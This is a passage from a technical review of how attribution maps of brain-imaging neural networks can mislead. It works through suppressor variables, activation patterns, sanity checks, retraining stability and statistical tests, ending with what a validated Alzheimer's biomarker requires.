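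$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Region one alone explains half the variation in the disease signal, and region two alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, because $x_1 - x_2 = z$. The best linear model therefore has weights of $(1, -1)$. Region two gets as much weight as region one, even though region two would show no difference between patients and controls.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with the heartbeat as the nuisance. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* has a version for functional connectivity, in which head motion lowers one connection that carries the signal and raises another that doesn't. The best weights are then 1 and 1, so the suppressor can't be identified by a negative weight.

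Stability checks won't reveal the problem. This model has only one best solution, so retraining it to convergence gives the same weights. Deleting region two raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, which correctly shows that the model depends on that region.

A suppressor's weight can be small or large. If region one contained a fifth as much of the nuisance, region two's weight would be −0.2. Haufe and colleagues construct a classifier in which the uninformative channel has twice the weight of the informative one, but rescaling the channels to the same spread would give the informative one the larger weight.

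Rescaling may not help when there are more regions. If ten regions each contain $z + d$ plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and an eleventh contains only $d$, the best model gives each of the ten a weight of 1/11 and the eleventh a weight of −10/11. The eleventh region would then be the brightest on the map, even though it is the only one the disease doesn't affect.

### From weights to activation patterns

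Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for linear models. The weights describe how to combine the regions to extract the signal, but a researcher looking for diseased regions wants to know how strongly the signal appears in each one. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements gives the answer:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

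The result is the activation pattern, in which each entry is the covariance between one region and the model's output. The output here is $z$, and region two contains none of it, so its score falls to zero. The full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which is 1 in this example.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal was in two corners, and a much stronger distractor was in one of those corners and a third. The weights of three linear classifiers correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, while the activation patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99.

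All three classifiers consistently gave large weights to the corner that contained only the distractor across the simulations. Repeating the experiment would therefore have made the false finding look more secure. One classifier had a penalty that favours a small number of non-zero weights, but it still gave that corner large weights, since a model may need the distractor to predict well.

For ordinary least-squares regression, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance between each region and the target. Researchers can calculate this covariance without training a model, and in the simulation it recovered the signal as well as the activation patterns did. The correction rules out a misleading region, but in this case researchers would learn as much about the disease by testing each region separately.

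### Where the correction fails

An activation pattern describes the model's output, so it is misleading if the output still contains the nuisance. Suppose a model subtracts only half of the nuisance, with weights of $(1, -0.5)$. Its output is $z + 0.5d$, which still explains 80% of the variation in the disease signal. The covariances are now 1.5 and 0.5, so region two reappears on the map with a third of region one's score. Many of the imaging models in earlier sections explain far less than 80% of the variation in their target.

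The nuisance may also correlate with the disease. If patients move more in the scanner, so that $z$ and $d$ correlate at 0.3, the model with weights of $(1, -1)$ still recovers $z$ exactly, but its activation pattern is $(1.3, 0.3)$. Region two now differs between patients and controls, but only because of motion. Haufe and colleagues point out that data analysis can't distinguish such artificial correlations from natural ones. The correction therefore doesn't remove shortcuts, including any that skull-stripping creates.

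A non-linear network has no single set of weights to transform, and Haufe and colleagues expect an exact formula for such models only in very special cases. Researchers can still calculate the covariance between each feature and the model's output. *Multilayer meta-matching* and *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* do this for kernel ridge regression, which predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar brains.

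However, covariance detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose a network's output were $x^2$, where $x$ is how far a region's volume lies above or below average. Unusually small and large volumes would both raise the output, and if volumes were distributed symmetrically around the average, these effects would cancel. The covariance would then be zero, even though the output depends only on that region. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) avoids this problem by measuring how much the average output varies with the region's value, but it requires the distribution of the data, which is generally unknown. The activation pattern and FIRM also describe a whole group, so neither can replace an attribution map for a single patient.

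### Which explanation methods score suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common methods give in a similar two-feature problem. Only one feature differed between the classes, but its noise was correlated with the noise in the other feature, the suppressor. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. So did counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision.

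The table applies the same calculation to the example above, using a person with a disease signal of 1 and a nuisance of 2, whose measurements are therefore 3 and 2. The baseline is the average person, with measurements of zero, and $z$ and $d$ are normally distributed.

| Method | Region one | Region two (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP with independent filling | 3 | −2 |
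| SHAP with conditional filling | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Increase in mean squared error after setting the region to its average in everyone | 2 | 1 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

For a person with the same nuisance but no disease signal, Input×Gradient would give the two regions scores of 2 and −2. Both would be bright on the map, although neither shows any sign of the disease.

Conditional SHAP, which fills in missing values from the correlated features, makes the suppressor's score smaller here but doesn't remove it. The activation pattern and FIRM give the suppressor a score of zero in Wilming and colleagues' problem. Both use the correlations between features in the data, whereas the gradient depends only on the model. Using the correlations isn't enough to guarantee a score of zero, though, because conditional SHAP uses them too.

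The fourth row of the table matters for a common test of an explanation method's faithfulness, which deletes the highest-scoring features and measures how much worse the model performs. Wilming and colleagues show that deleting a suppressor makes the model worse, so methods that mark suppressors score better on this test.

An earlier experiment on images produced the same pattern of results. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 small artificial images each. As in Haufe and colleagues' simulation, one corner contained only the signal, one only the distractor and one both. Permutation tests, which shuffle one feature's values between images, marked the distractor-only corner in group maps, as did LRP, LIME, SHAP and the gradient. LRP and the permutation tests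 scored that corner well above the signal-only corner.

The researchers used the area under the curve to measure how well each group map separated the informative pixels from the rest. LIME and the permutation tests levelled off at about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, while activation patterns and FIRM came close to 1 when the signal was strong. PatternNet, which applies activation patterns to each unit of a neural network, also did well. However, its maps of single images barely resembled those images and looked much like its group maps. It had found the informative pixels mainly from the training data as a whole, so its maps would show little about what distinguishes one patient from another.

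These classifiers were linear, so the results apply only indirectly to deep networks. Clark and colleagues cite later experiments in which suppressors also appeared on the maps of non-linear models.

### Conspicuous features

In images, how much a feature stands out may matter more than whether it is informative or a suppressor. In the watermark experiment that Clark and colleagues published in February 2026, one training condition had the watermark equally often on cats and dogs. This condition also tests for suppression, because the watermark doesn't indicate which animal is shown, but a network could learn to subtract it to identify the animal underneath.

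The watermark scored lower for these networks than for networks that had never seen one, where it scored highest. If suppression determined the scores, the watermark would have scored higher for these networks. In all three training conditions, the watermarked area scored about twice the photograph's average when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative score, while training explained 8% to 31%. Most of the effect of training came from the networks that had never seen a watermark.

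Their second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs, 15,000 of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one training set, the researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs, so lightness was a useful clue to the category. In another, they darkened a quarter and brightened a quarter of each group, which made lightness useless as a clue. A third set had normal lightness.

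The networks trained on the first set relied heavily on lightness, as shown by the fall in their area under the curve from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer a clue. Yet Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and both versions of LRP gave lightness a larger share of the score in bright photographs and a smaller share in dark ones, regardless of which set the network was trained on. The exception was deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation, where altered lightness raised the share only for networks that had learned to use lightness as a clue.

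The attribution formulas may explain part of this result. On a scale from 0 to 1, average lightness was about 0.33 in the darkened photographs and 0.67 in the brightened ones. A method that multiplies the gradient by the distance from a black baseline would give lightness about twice the score in the brightened photographs, even if the gradient stayed the same. That score could correctly measure lightness's contribution relative to black, but it would be poor evidence that the network had learned to use lightness.

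The experiments used photographs, one type of convolutional network and the explanation methods' default settings, so the size of the effect on brain scans is unknown. But Clark and colleagues warn that the same bias could make a method look successful at finding brain lesions, because lesions often stand out from surrounding tissue. A high score for such a lesion is weak evidence that the network used it for the diagnosis.

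### Do activation patterns repeat better than weights?

Activation patterns should repeat better from one sample to the next, because they depend less on how a model divides the weight between similar regions. In the earlier example of the left and right hippocampus, two trainings ended with weights of (0.75, −0.14) and (−0.14, 0.75). The two volumes correlate at 0.95, so multiplying by their covariance matrix gives

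$$(0.62,\ 0.57) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0.57,\ 0.62).$$

The scores now nearly match, and the misleading negative sign is gone, but the order of the regions still reverses. For two standardised regions that correlate at $r$, the difference between their scores is always $1 - r$ times the difference between their weights, so the correction can't change which one ranks first. It makes the scores more repeatable but doesn't show which hippocampus matters more.

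The two studies of model weights in the previous section, which both predicted behaviour from functional connectivity, also measured the effect of this correction. In the smaller study, Tian and Zalesky found that it was one of the adjustments that helped only slightly. They also found that tests of each connection on its own were marginally more reliable than the models' weights.

Chen used 5,260 children and 36 measures of behaviour, and split the children into two halves that shared no scanning site, a stricter test than splitting them at random. The corrected weights reached average intraclass correlations of 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health, compared with the 0.75 given earlier for cognition. The original weights were unreliable even in this large sample. The corrected weights were also much more reliable than correlations between single connections and behaviour.

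Prediction accuracy, as well as sample size, may explain part of the gap between the studies. Chen found that the corrected weights were more reliable for behaviours that the models predicted better, and Tian and Zalesky's predictions correlated with the real cognitive scores at only 0.2 to 0.4.

Most of these models were linear. Both studies used ridge regression and the lasso, which are linear regressions that penalise large weights. Tian and Zalesky also used connectome-based predictive modelling, which adds up selected connections and fits a straight line to the total. Both studies used kernel ridge regression too. Chen's version is linear in each person's standardised connectivity because it measures similarity between people by correlation. Chen's random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the only clearly non-linear model. Neither study tested a deep network, so the results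 don't show whether the correction would make a deep network's scores more repeatable.

Repeatability doesn't make a score correct either. Chen proves that reliability is necessary for low error in importance scores, but not sufficient. In the two-region model, for example, region two's weight would come out very close to −1 in every sample of a million people, and it still wouldn't be evidence of disease there.

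### Auditing the model or finding the disease

Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. That is a sensible requirement for finding diseased regions, but someone auditing the model also needs to know about suppressors. If a new hospital's software removed the nuisance from region one but not from region two, the model would output $z - d$, and the variation it explains would fall from 100% to 50%. An auditor could have seen from the gradient map of $(1, -1)$ that errors in region two affect the prediction, but not from the activation pattern of $(1, 0)$.

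The activation pattern can also mark regions that the model ignores. If a model uses only the left hippocampus, the right one still gets a score of 0.95 because the two volumes are strongly correlated. That score is useful to a researcher studying the disease but wrong as a description of the model.

In an audit, a method that gives a suppressor a score is working correctly. Overall brain size is a suppressor for Siegel and colleagues' corrected targets, because it is unrelated to the corrected hippocampal volume but helps a network predict it. A model that uses a suppressor isn't necessarily faulty. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the networks trained with equally common watermarks had an area under the curve of about 0.89 on photographs with or without them. Changing those networks to ignore the watermark would have been unnecessary and might have made them less accurate.

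A model can use a region that the disease does not affect, so the map is not a list of diseased regions. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women, but is diagnosed from a physiological measure, such as a blood marker, whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose the disease more accurately. A high score for sex would correctly show that the model uses it, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

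## How can a map be checked before it is reported?

A map can mislead because the explanation method misdescribes the network, because another training run would have produced a different network, or because the network relies on something other than the disease. Most checks address only one or two of these problems, so a map that passes one may still mislead for another reason.

### Stability under retraining

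One check is to train the network again and see whether the map stays the same. The best evidence for this check comes from *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (Medical Image Analysis, 2026). The researchers applied eight explanation methods to structural scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, using two tasks and several network designs. They then tested seven metrics meant to score map quality by comparing each with voxel-based morphometry (a voxel-by-voxel comparison of anatomy), associations with regional volumes, and radiologists' judgements.

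Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with this evidence, and the network's design often affected them significantly. Only stability across random starts tracked all three kinds of evidence, separated the quality of the method from the effect of the network's design, and took little compute.

This is a good reason to measure stability, but a map can agree with morphometry without being faithful. In the earlier example, a method that only traces the edges of the ventricles produces maps that change little when the network is retrained. Patients with Alzheimer's disease have wider ventricles, so these maps would also match morphometry, and a radiologist might find them plausible. The method could therefore do well in this study whatever the networks had learned.

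A method can give stable maps that are wrong, and LRP may be an example. It gave the most stable maps across Eitel and Ritter's ten training runs, but it often marked tissue far from the target in the UK Biobank benchmark. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that ranking methods by stability assumes that the network's interpretations stay the same when it is retrained. If the network relies on different regions each time, a faithful method should give different maps.

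*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate stability scores for input noise, redundant features, retraining and shifts in the data. Each score is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the map. Separate scores help to locate a problem. However, a method that returned the same map for every scan and network would have $\Delta = 0$, and so a perfect score, for noise, retraining and data shifts. The researchers say that their index complements tests of faithfulness rather than replacing them.

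### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can test whether a stable map depends on the network at all by comparing it with the map from a network with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this with a large photograph classifier and with smaller networks for digits and clothing. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps at each step.

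The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same, even when the whole network was randomized. Guided backpropagation was also the second most stable method in Eitel and Ritter's experiment, so its stability there may be weak evidence of what the networks learned.

Results for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the scores were signed, but stayed high if absolute values were used. In the absolute-value maps, the bird in one photograph also remained visible. Both methods multiply the gradients by the input, so the image still appears in the map even if the gradients are noise.

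The same thing would happen with brain scans. In a skull-stripped scan, a quarter of the voxels might be brain, with a value of 1, and the rest zero. Multiplying this scan by two independent sets of normally distributed random gradients gives two signed maps with a correlation of zero, but their absolute values correlate at 0.57 because both maps are zero outside the brain. Within the brain, the absolute values are also uncorrelated. Researchers should therefore compare maps only inside the brain and report the result with and without signs.

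*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows LRP maps in which a bird's outline remains visible after several blocks of layers are randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that maps from DeepLIFT and from methods that leave the ordinary gradient calculation unchanged do change when the weights are randomised.

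Two invented methods show why retraining and randomisation belong together. The first three columns give the sources of the variation in each method's maps.

| | The scan itself | What every trained network learns | Differences between networks | Correlation after retraining | Correlation with a random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Method B | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0 |

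Both methods are equally stable after retraining, but only method B's stability is evidence that the networks learned the same thing.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. In a brain study, researchers would shuffle the diagnoses and train the network again. If the hippocampus were just as bright in the new map as in the original, its brightness in the original would be no evidence that it separates patients from controls.

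A method that returned random numbers would pass these tests, so passing them is weak evidence that a map is correct. Grad-CAM passed, but it never found the left putamen in the UK Biobank benchmark.

### Explaining an averaged network

If retraining changes the map, researchers can combine several networks instead of choosing one. They can average the networks' importance scores, or average their predictions and explain the combined model. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that explaining the combined model is more accurate for some measures of importance.

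Their main example defines a region's importance as the increase in error when researchers leave the region out and train again. The true importance is the increase for the best possible model. A real network has some extra error, which distorts the result. Averaging the scores of ten networks leaves the average extra error unchanged, whereas averaging their predictions cancels part of it. If the extra error comes entirely from randomness in training, and the errors of any two of $B$ networks correlate at $\rho$, averaging multiplies the extra error by

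$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}.$$

With ten networks and $\rho = 0.5$, this factor is 0.55. The table applies it to invented errors.

| | Error with the region | Error without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible model | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Average over ten separate networks | 1.40 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| One model that averages their predictions | 1.22 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

If the networks' errors correlated at 0.9, the factor would be 0.91 and averaging would hardly help.

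Paillard and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with 20 features, where they could estimate the true importance from very large samples. With 512 cases and 100 repetitions, explaining the averaged model gave smaller errors and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Rankings also agreed better between cross-validation folds. On gene data from 572 breast cancer patients, they scrambled 40 of 50 genes and left the other ten, all known cancer genes, intact. Explaining the averaged model placed more of these ten near the top of the ranking.

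The averaged model also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants, explaining 62% of the variation, compared with 54% for a typical single model. It gave clear importance to two proteins linked to insulin and fat mass, while the averages of the single models' importance scores were hard to distinguish from zero.

The advantage depends on the measure. It was large for measures that compare the errors of different models, but small for those that shuffle a feature within one model. For Integrated Gradients it disappears, because

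$$\mathrm{IG}\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_b f_b\Big) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \mathrm{IG}(f_b).$$

For plain gradients and Input×Gradient, averaging the networks' maps also gives the same result as mapping the averaged model, but only if the scores keep their signs. If a region scores +2 in one network and −2 in another, the map of the averaged model gives it zero, while the average of the absolute scores is 2. Researchers who want to describe the averaged model should therefore average first and remove the signs afterwards. With methods that use non-linear rules, such as Grad-CAM and most forms of LRP, the average of the maps can differ from the map of the averaged model even when the scores are signed.

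Paillard and colleagues used only tabular data, so it is unknown how much, if at all, averaging helps with networks that read whole scans. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the networks share, such as relying on a cue from the scanner.

### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

Another common suggestion is to trust the regions that several explanation methods mark. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for networks that process electrical recordings of the brain, averages the rank correlations between all pairs of methods and treats a high average as strong robustness.

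That average depends on which methods researchers include. Suppose that Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient correlate at 0.96, as in the November 2026 study by Rahman and colleagues, and that the plain gradient correlates at 0.3 with each of them. The three pairs would average 0.52. Adding a similar method, such as DeepLIFT, that correlates at 0.96 with the first two and 0.3 with the plain gradient would raise the average to 0.63 but add almost no independent evidence.

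A majority vote has the same weakness. In the multiple sclerosis comparison by Siegel and colleagues, the vote would be four methods to three for higher ventricle scores in patients. Leaving out Excitation Backprop, a near-duplicate of LRP, would make it a tie.

If a check requires every method to agree, it can succeed no more often than the worst method. In the UK Biobank benchmark, SmoothGrad alone found the hippocampus in 99% of people, but a rule that required both SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM to find it would have succeeded in at most 6%.

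Unrelated methods can also make the same mistake, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out in its comparison of explanations of flood detection from radar images. For example, LIME and Integrated Gradients work differently, but both mark the suppressor variables discussed in the previous section.

*Position* (2026) argues that stability is a property of a network and an explanation method together, so a claim of stability should name the method. If a network's explanations appear stable with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, but unstable with Grad-CAM++, a combined score hides the conflict without resolving it.

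When two methods disagree, it is useful to investigate why. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same features, then comparing how they define the output when features are missing. It is safer to choose the method for the main result in advance, based on tests with known targets, and to report the other methods' results alongside it.

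### Removing the marked region

Removing a region that a network relies on should change its output, but the unrealistic hole left in the scan can also change it. Munroe and colleagues describe an alternative, the Swap Test, in which a researcher copies a patch from a patient's scan into the same place in a healthy person's scan, measures how much the output changes, and averages the results over several healthy people. The altered scan looks more realistic than one with a hole, though the patch may not fit its surroundings exactly.

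The result can depend on the test used. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, while an insertion test adds them first to an empty image. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that the two tests gave contradictory results on photographs and medical images.

Researchers also have to decide whether to retrain the network after removing a region. Testing the same network shows whether it depends on the region, while retraining shows whether the region adds information that the rest of the brain lacks. For example, the earlier model predicts a score from the left hippocampus alone, although the right one carries nearly the same information. Replacing the left volume with its average lowers the variation this model explains from 36% to zero, so the model does depend on it. But a new model trained without the left hippocampus still explains 36.0%, compared with 36.9% for the best model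 with both, so the left hippocampus adds little information.

Researchers should compare the effect of removing a region with the effect of removing other regions of the same size. A large effect still doesn't show that the disease affects the region, because predictions also get worse when researchers remove a suppressor, a region the model uses only to correct for noise in other regions.

### Known targets, new people and repeat scans

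Tests with known targets check the explanation method, not the disease map itself. Their results may not carry over to a different network design or type of scan, so a team should ideally run a small version on its own data. For example, it could train its usual network to predict hippocampal volume, corrected for the volume of the rest of the brain, and see whether the chosen method marks the hippocampus. Failure would be a good reason not to use that method for the disease map, while success would be weaker evidence in its favor, since a disease may involve many regions at once.

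Repeating the analysis in a second cohort can reveal cues that exist only in the first, such as a link between diagnosis and scanner. Agreement between cohorts means little unless we also know how closely the maps agree when the model is retrained within each cohort.

For claims about individual patients, Bhat and colleagues recommend the repeat scans and permutation test they used, and advise treating agreement within one session as an upper bound. They also tested whether large brain networks score higher simply because deleting them removes more connections, a check other studies could run. The average rank correlation between the scores and the number of deleted connections was only −0.11 to −0.16, so size doesn't explain their rankings.

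### Tests with a known rate of false alarms

A ranking of regions doesn't show how often a region would rank highly by chance. Testing each region separately can produce many false alarms. If a researcher tests 116 irrelevant regions at the usual 5% level, about six will appear important, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.7% if the tests are independent.

*Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (Paillard, Collas and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that limits this chance to 5%. The test replaces a region's values with random values that are plausible given the other regions, then measures how much the prediction error rises. If the region adds no information beyond the other regions, the error shouldn't rise.

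Correlated regions make this difficult. In a linear model of two regions that correlate at $\rho$, each region's importance is $1 - \rho^2$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, that is less than a tenth, so the two hippocampi could each appear unimportant even though together they predict the disease well.

The test therefore also examines groups. A clustering algorithm arranges similar regions in a tree, from single regions up to the whole brain, and the researchers test every group in it. A group's adjusted p-value is the largest of its own and those of all the groups that contain it:

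$$p^{\text{adj}}_G = \max_{D \supseteq G} p_D.$$

A region can pass only if every larger group that contains it also passes. The researchers then multiply the region's p-value by the number of regions, so with 116 regions the p-value must be below about 0.0004 before this adjustment. If the left and right hippocampi are too similar to separate, the test can still report that the pair matters.

In simulations with 400 cases and 124 features, the method controlled false alarms even at very high correlations, and found as many relevant features as a version without the tree. The researchers also applied it to grey matter in 116 regions from 1,616 ADNI participants, using a support vector classifier. It found groups of regions that they consider biologically plausible for Alzheimer's disease.

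The guarantee assumes that the model comes close to the best possible predictor. The p-values could also be too small, because they come from cross-validation folds that share most of their training data. The test uses regional measurements, not the voxels of a whole scan.

It doesn't exclude suppressors either, because they do improve the prediction. In the earlier two-region example, replacing the suppressor with values that are plausible given the other region raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, so the suppressor would pass with enough data.

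### Predicting the disease's effect directly

To find what a disease does to the brain, researchers can train a generative network instead of explaining a classifier. The network turns a patient's scan into an image of the scan the same person might have had without the disease, and the difference between the two is the map. Eight of the 75 studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed used generative models for explanation.

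This approach aims to show every visible effect of the disease, whereas a classifier may need only one of them. Researchers can also check a network's prediction of how the scan of someone with mild cognitive impairment will change with Alzheimer's disease. If that person develops the disease, they can compare the prediction with a later scan. Munroe and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind by Bass and colleagues, in which both generative methods and ordinary attribution maps are tested against a real disease map.

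A generative network learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of scans, including any difference between the scanners used. Its map also doesn't show how a separate classifier makes decisions, so it can't replace an attribution map in an audit of that classifier.

### A plan with 60 maps

Suppose a team has scans from ADNI and OASIS-3 and wants to report which regions an Alzheimer's classifier relies on. It trains ten networks on each cohort, changing only the random initialization. It applies SmoothGrad to measure sensitivity, Integrated Gradients to measure contributions relative to an average brain, and the Swap Test to measure the effect of exchanging tissue. Averaging the maps over the test patients in each cohort gives $10 \times 3 \times 2 = 60$ group maps.

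These make 1,770 possible pairs, but only some of the comparisons are useful.

| What differs between the two maps | Pairs | What their agreement measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 270 | The effect of retraining |
| Explanation method | 60 | The effect of the method on the same network |
| Cohort and training run | 300 | The effect of the cohort, mixed with retraining |
| Method, together with training run or cohort | 1,140 | A mixture that is hard to interpret |

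Suppose the average correlation between maps is 0.80 after retraining alone and 0.60 between cohorts. Retraining would limit the agreement between cohorts to about 0.80, so the corrected correlation is $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$. The cohort makes a real difference, but a smaller one than the uncorrected 0.60 would suggest. If the correlation between cohorts were 0.78, changing the cohort would have almost no effect beyond that of retraining.

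The team can also apply each network to the other cohort without retraining it, which gives another 60 maps. Comparing a network's maps of the two cohorts shows the effect of the people and their scans, because the network stays the same. Comparing the two sets of networks on the same people shows the effect of training on different cohorts, again mixed with the effect of retraining.

A table of individual regions is easier to interpret than correlations alone. The invented figures below show how many of the ten networks in each cohort rank a region in their top ten, with ADNI first and OASIS-3 second.

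| Region | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Swap Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 10, 9 | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |
| Ventricles | 2, 1 | 9, 8 | 3, 2 |
| Insula | 8, 1 | 9, 0 | 8, 1 |
| Thalamus | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 5, 5 |

The hippocampus appears in almost every map. The result for the ventricles depends on the attribution method, and the insula matters only in ADNI, perhaps because of a cue specific to that dataset. The thalamus appears in about half the networks, so a team that trained only one network could have reported or missed it by chance.

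As a control, the team should make the same table for ten untrained networks with random weights. If the hippocampus also reached the top ten in nine of those, its high counts would come from the scans or the methods, not from what the networks learned.

The team should choose its main method, baseline, atlas and how to handle signs before looking at the maps. The report should give the accuracy of all 20 networks, the three kinds of agreement, the table of regions and the random-weight control. Because the 270 retraining pairs come from 20 networks, the team should calculate the uncertainty by resampling networks instead of treating the pairs as independent.

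Group maps can't show whether one patient's map is repeatable. That would require repeat scans of the same patient. A suppressor, or a shortcut that exists in both cohorts, could appear in all 60 maps. The covariance between each region and the network's output can help identify a suppressor. To test for a suspected shortcut, the team would have to change that cue in the scans without altering the anatomy and see whether the predictions change.

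## Which biomarker claims survive these problems?

Few published maps have passed even the simplest checks from the previous section. Some claims based on them may still be correct, because a claim about a brain region can have support that doesn't depend on any map.

### What researchers have checked

Munroe and colleagues reviewed 75 studies that explained deep networks trained on brain scans, and counted how many had tested their explanations.

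| What the study did | Studies out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Did not test whether the explanations were robust | 62 |
| Did not validate the explanations against known biology | 26 |
| Validated them only qualitatively, for example against regions named in earlier papers | 31 |
| Measured their agreement with a reference | 18 |

Munroe and colleagues name only two studies that varied the network's random initialization, one by Eitel and Ritter and one by Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues. Three studies trained the same network design on different datasets, and all three concluded that their maps were stable. In one of these, Jin and colleagues compared ADNI with Chinese patients, and the maps correlated at only 0.59.

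Seven of the 18 studies in the last row used generative models. Munroe and colleagues list none of the 18 under class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, although that family was among the most common.

Rahman, Calhoun and Plis published a survey in March 2026 of about 409 studies from 2017 to 2025. Their survey has no comparable count but describes the same habits. Researchers mostly chose explanation methods arbitrarily and supported the results with intuition and earlier findings. Rahman and colleagues found no study that justified its choice by a method's formal properties, such as completeness, and only one, by Qiu and colleagues, that compared its results with both post-mortem brain tissue and neurologists' judgement.

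A method's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. Siegel and colleagues tallied the methods used in two older reviews. In the more recent one, Grad-CAM and its variants made up 9 of 22 uses in brain imaging, and LRP made up three. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis still found heavy use of the Grad-CAM family and relatively little use of Integrated Gradients. Many published maps therefore come from Grad-CAM, which often missed known targets in the UK Biobank benchmark.

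### What a biomarker needs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish a joint glossary of biomarker terms, which requires a biomarker to be a defined characteristic that someone measures. A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease, while a prognostic one indicates its likely course. The glossary also distinguishes analytical validation, which establishes that the test measures accurately and repeatably, from clinical validation, which establishes that the result identifies or predicts what it is supposed to.

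A bright region on an attribution map isn't yet a defined characteristic. If the hippocampus is highlighted, the network may have responded to its volume, its intensity in the scan or the shape of its border, each of which would be a different measurement.

Hippocampal volume is an example of a clearly defined biomarker. In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) calculated the expected hippocampal volume for a person's age, sex, head size and scanner field strength. They classified people as having dementia if their hippocampi were more than 0.95 ml smaller than expected. Another team can apply this rule to new people, or scan the same person twice and check whether the classification changes.

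The hippocampus's attribution score could also serve as a measurement, but only if everyone used the same trained network, explanation method, baseline and scan preparation. Retraining the network would be like replacing the measuring instrument, so researchers would have to validate the new network.

### The hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease is the best case for attribution maps because researchers already know much about where it damages the brain. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues compared maps with a meta-analysis of 77 imaging studies that together reported 773 affected locations. They trained networks of five convolutional designs on 250 patients and 252 controls from ADNI, and the best was 87% accurate.

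The best Dice overlap with the meta-analysis was 0.55 for Integrated Gradients, 0.54 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.50 for LRP. If two maps mark the same number of voxels, a Dice coefficient of 0.55 means they share 55% of them. Two random maps that each covered a third of the brain would score about 0.33, so 0.55 is more impressive the less of the brain the maps cover.

The Guided Grad-CAM result warrants caution because the method's maps barely changed in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Comparing maps from an untrained network with the meta-analysis would show how much of the overlap comes from anatomy visible in any scan.

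Activation patterns from a linear support vector machine overlapped less, at 0.36. Wang and colleagues suggest that deep networks learn more meaningful features. But activation patterns and attribution maps measure different things, so the gap could also come from the formulas used to compute them.

Dyrba and colleagues tested whether the hippocampus's score correlates with its volume. They trained a network on grey matter maps from 663 ADNI participants, after removing the effects of age, sex, head size and scanner strength, and added up the LRP scores inside the hippocampus. In DELCODE, a German cohort not used in training, the correlation between this total and hippocampal volume was −0.87. Smaller hippocampi tended to have higher scores, as expected if the network uses shrinkage as evidence of disease.

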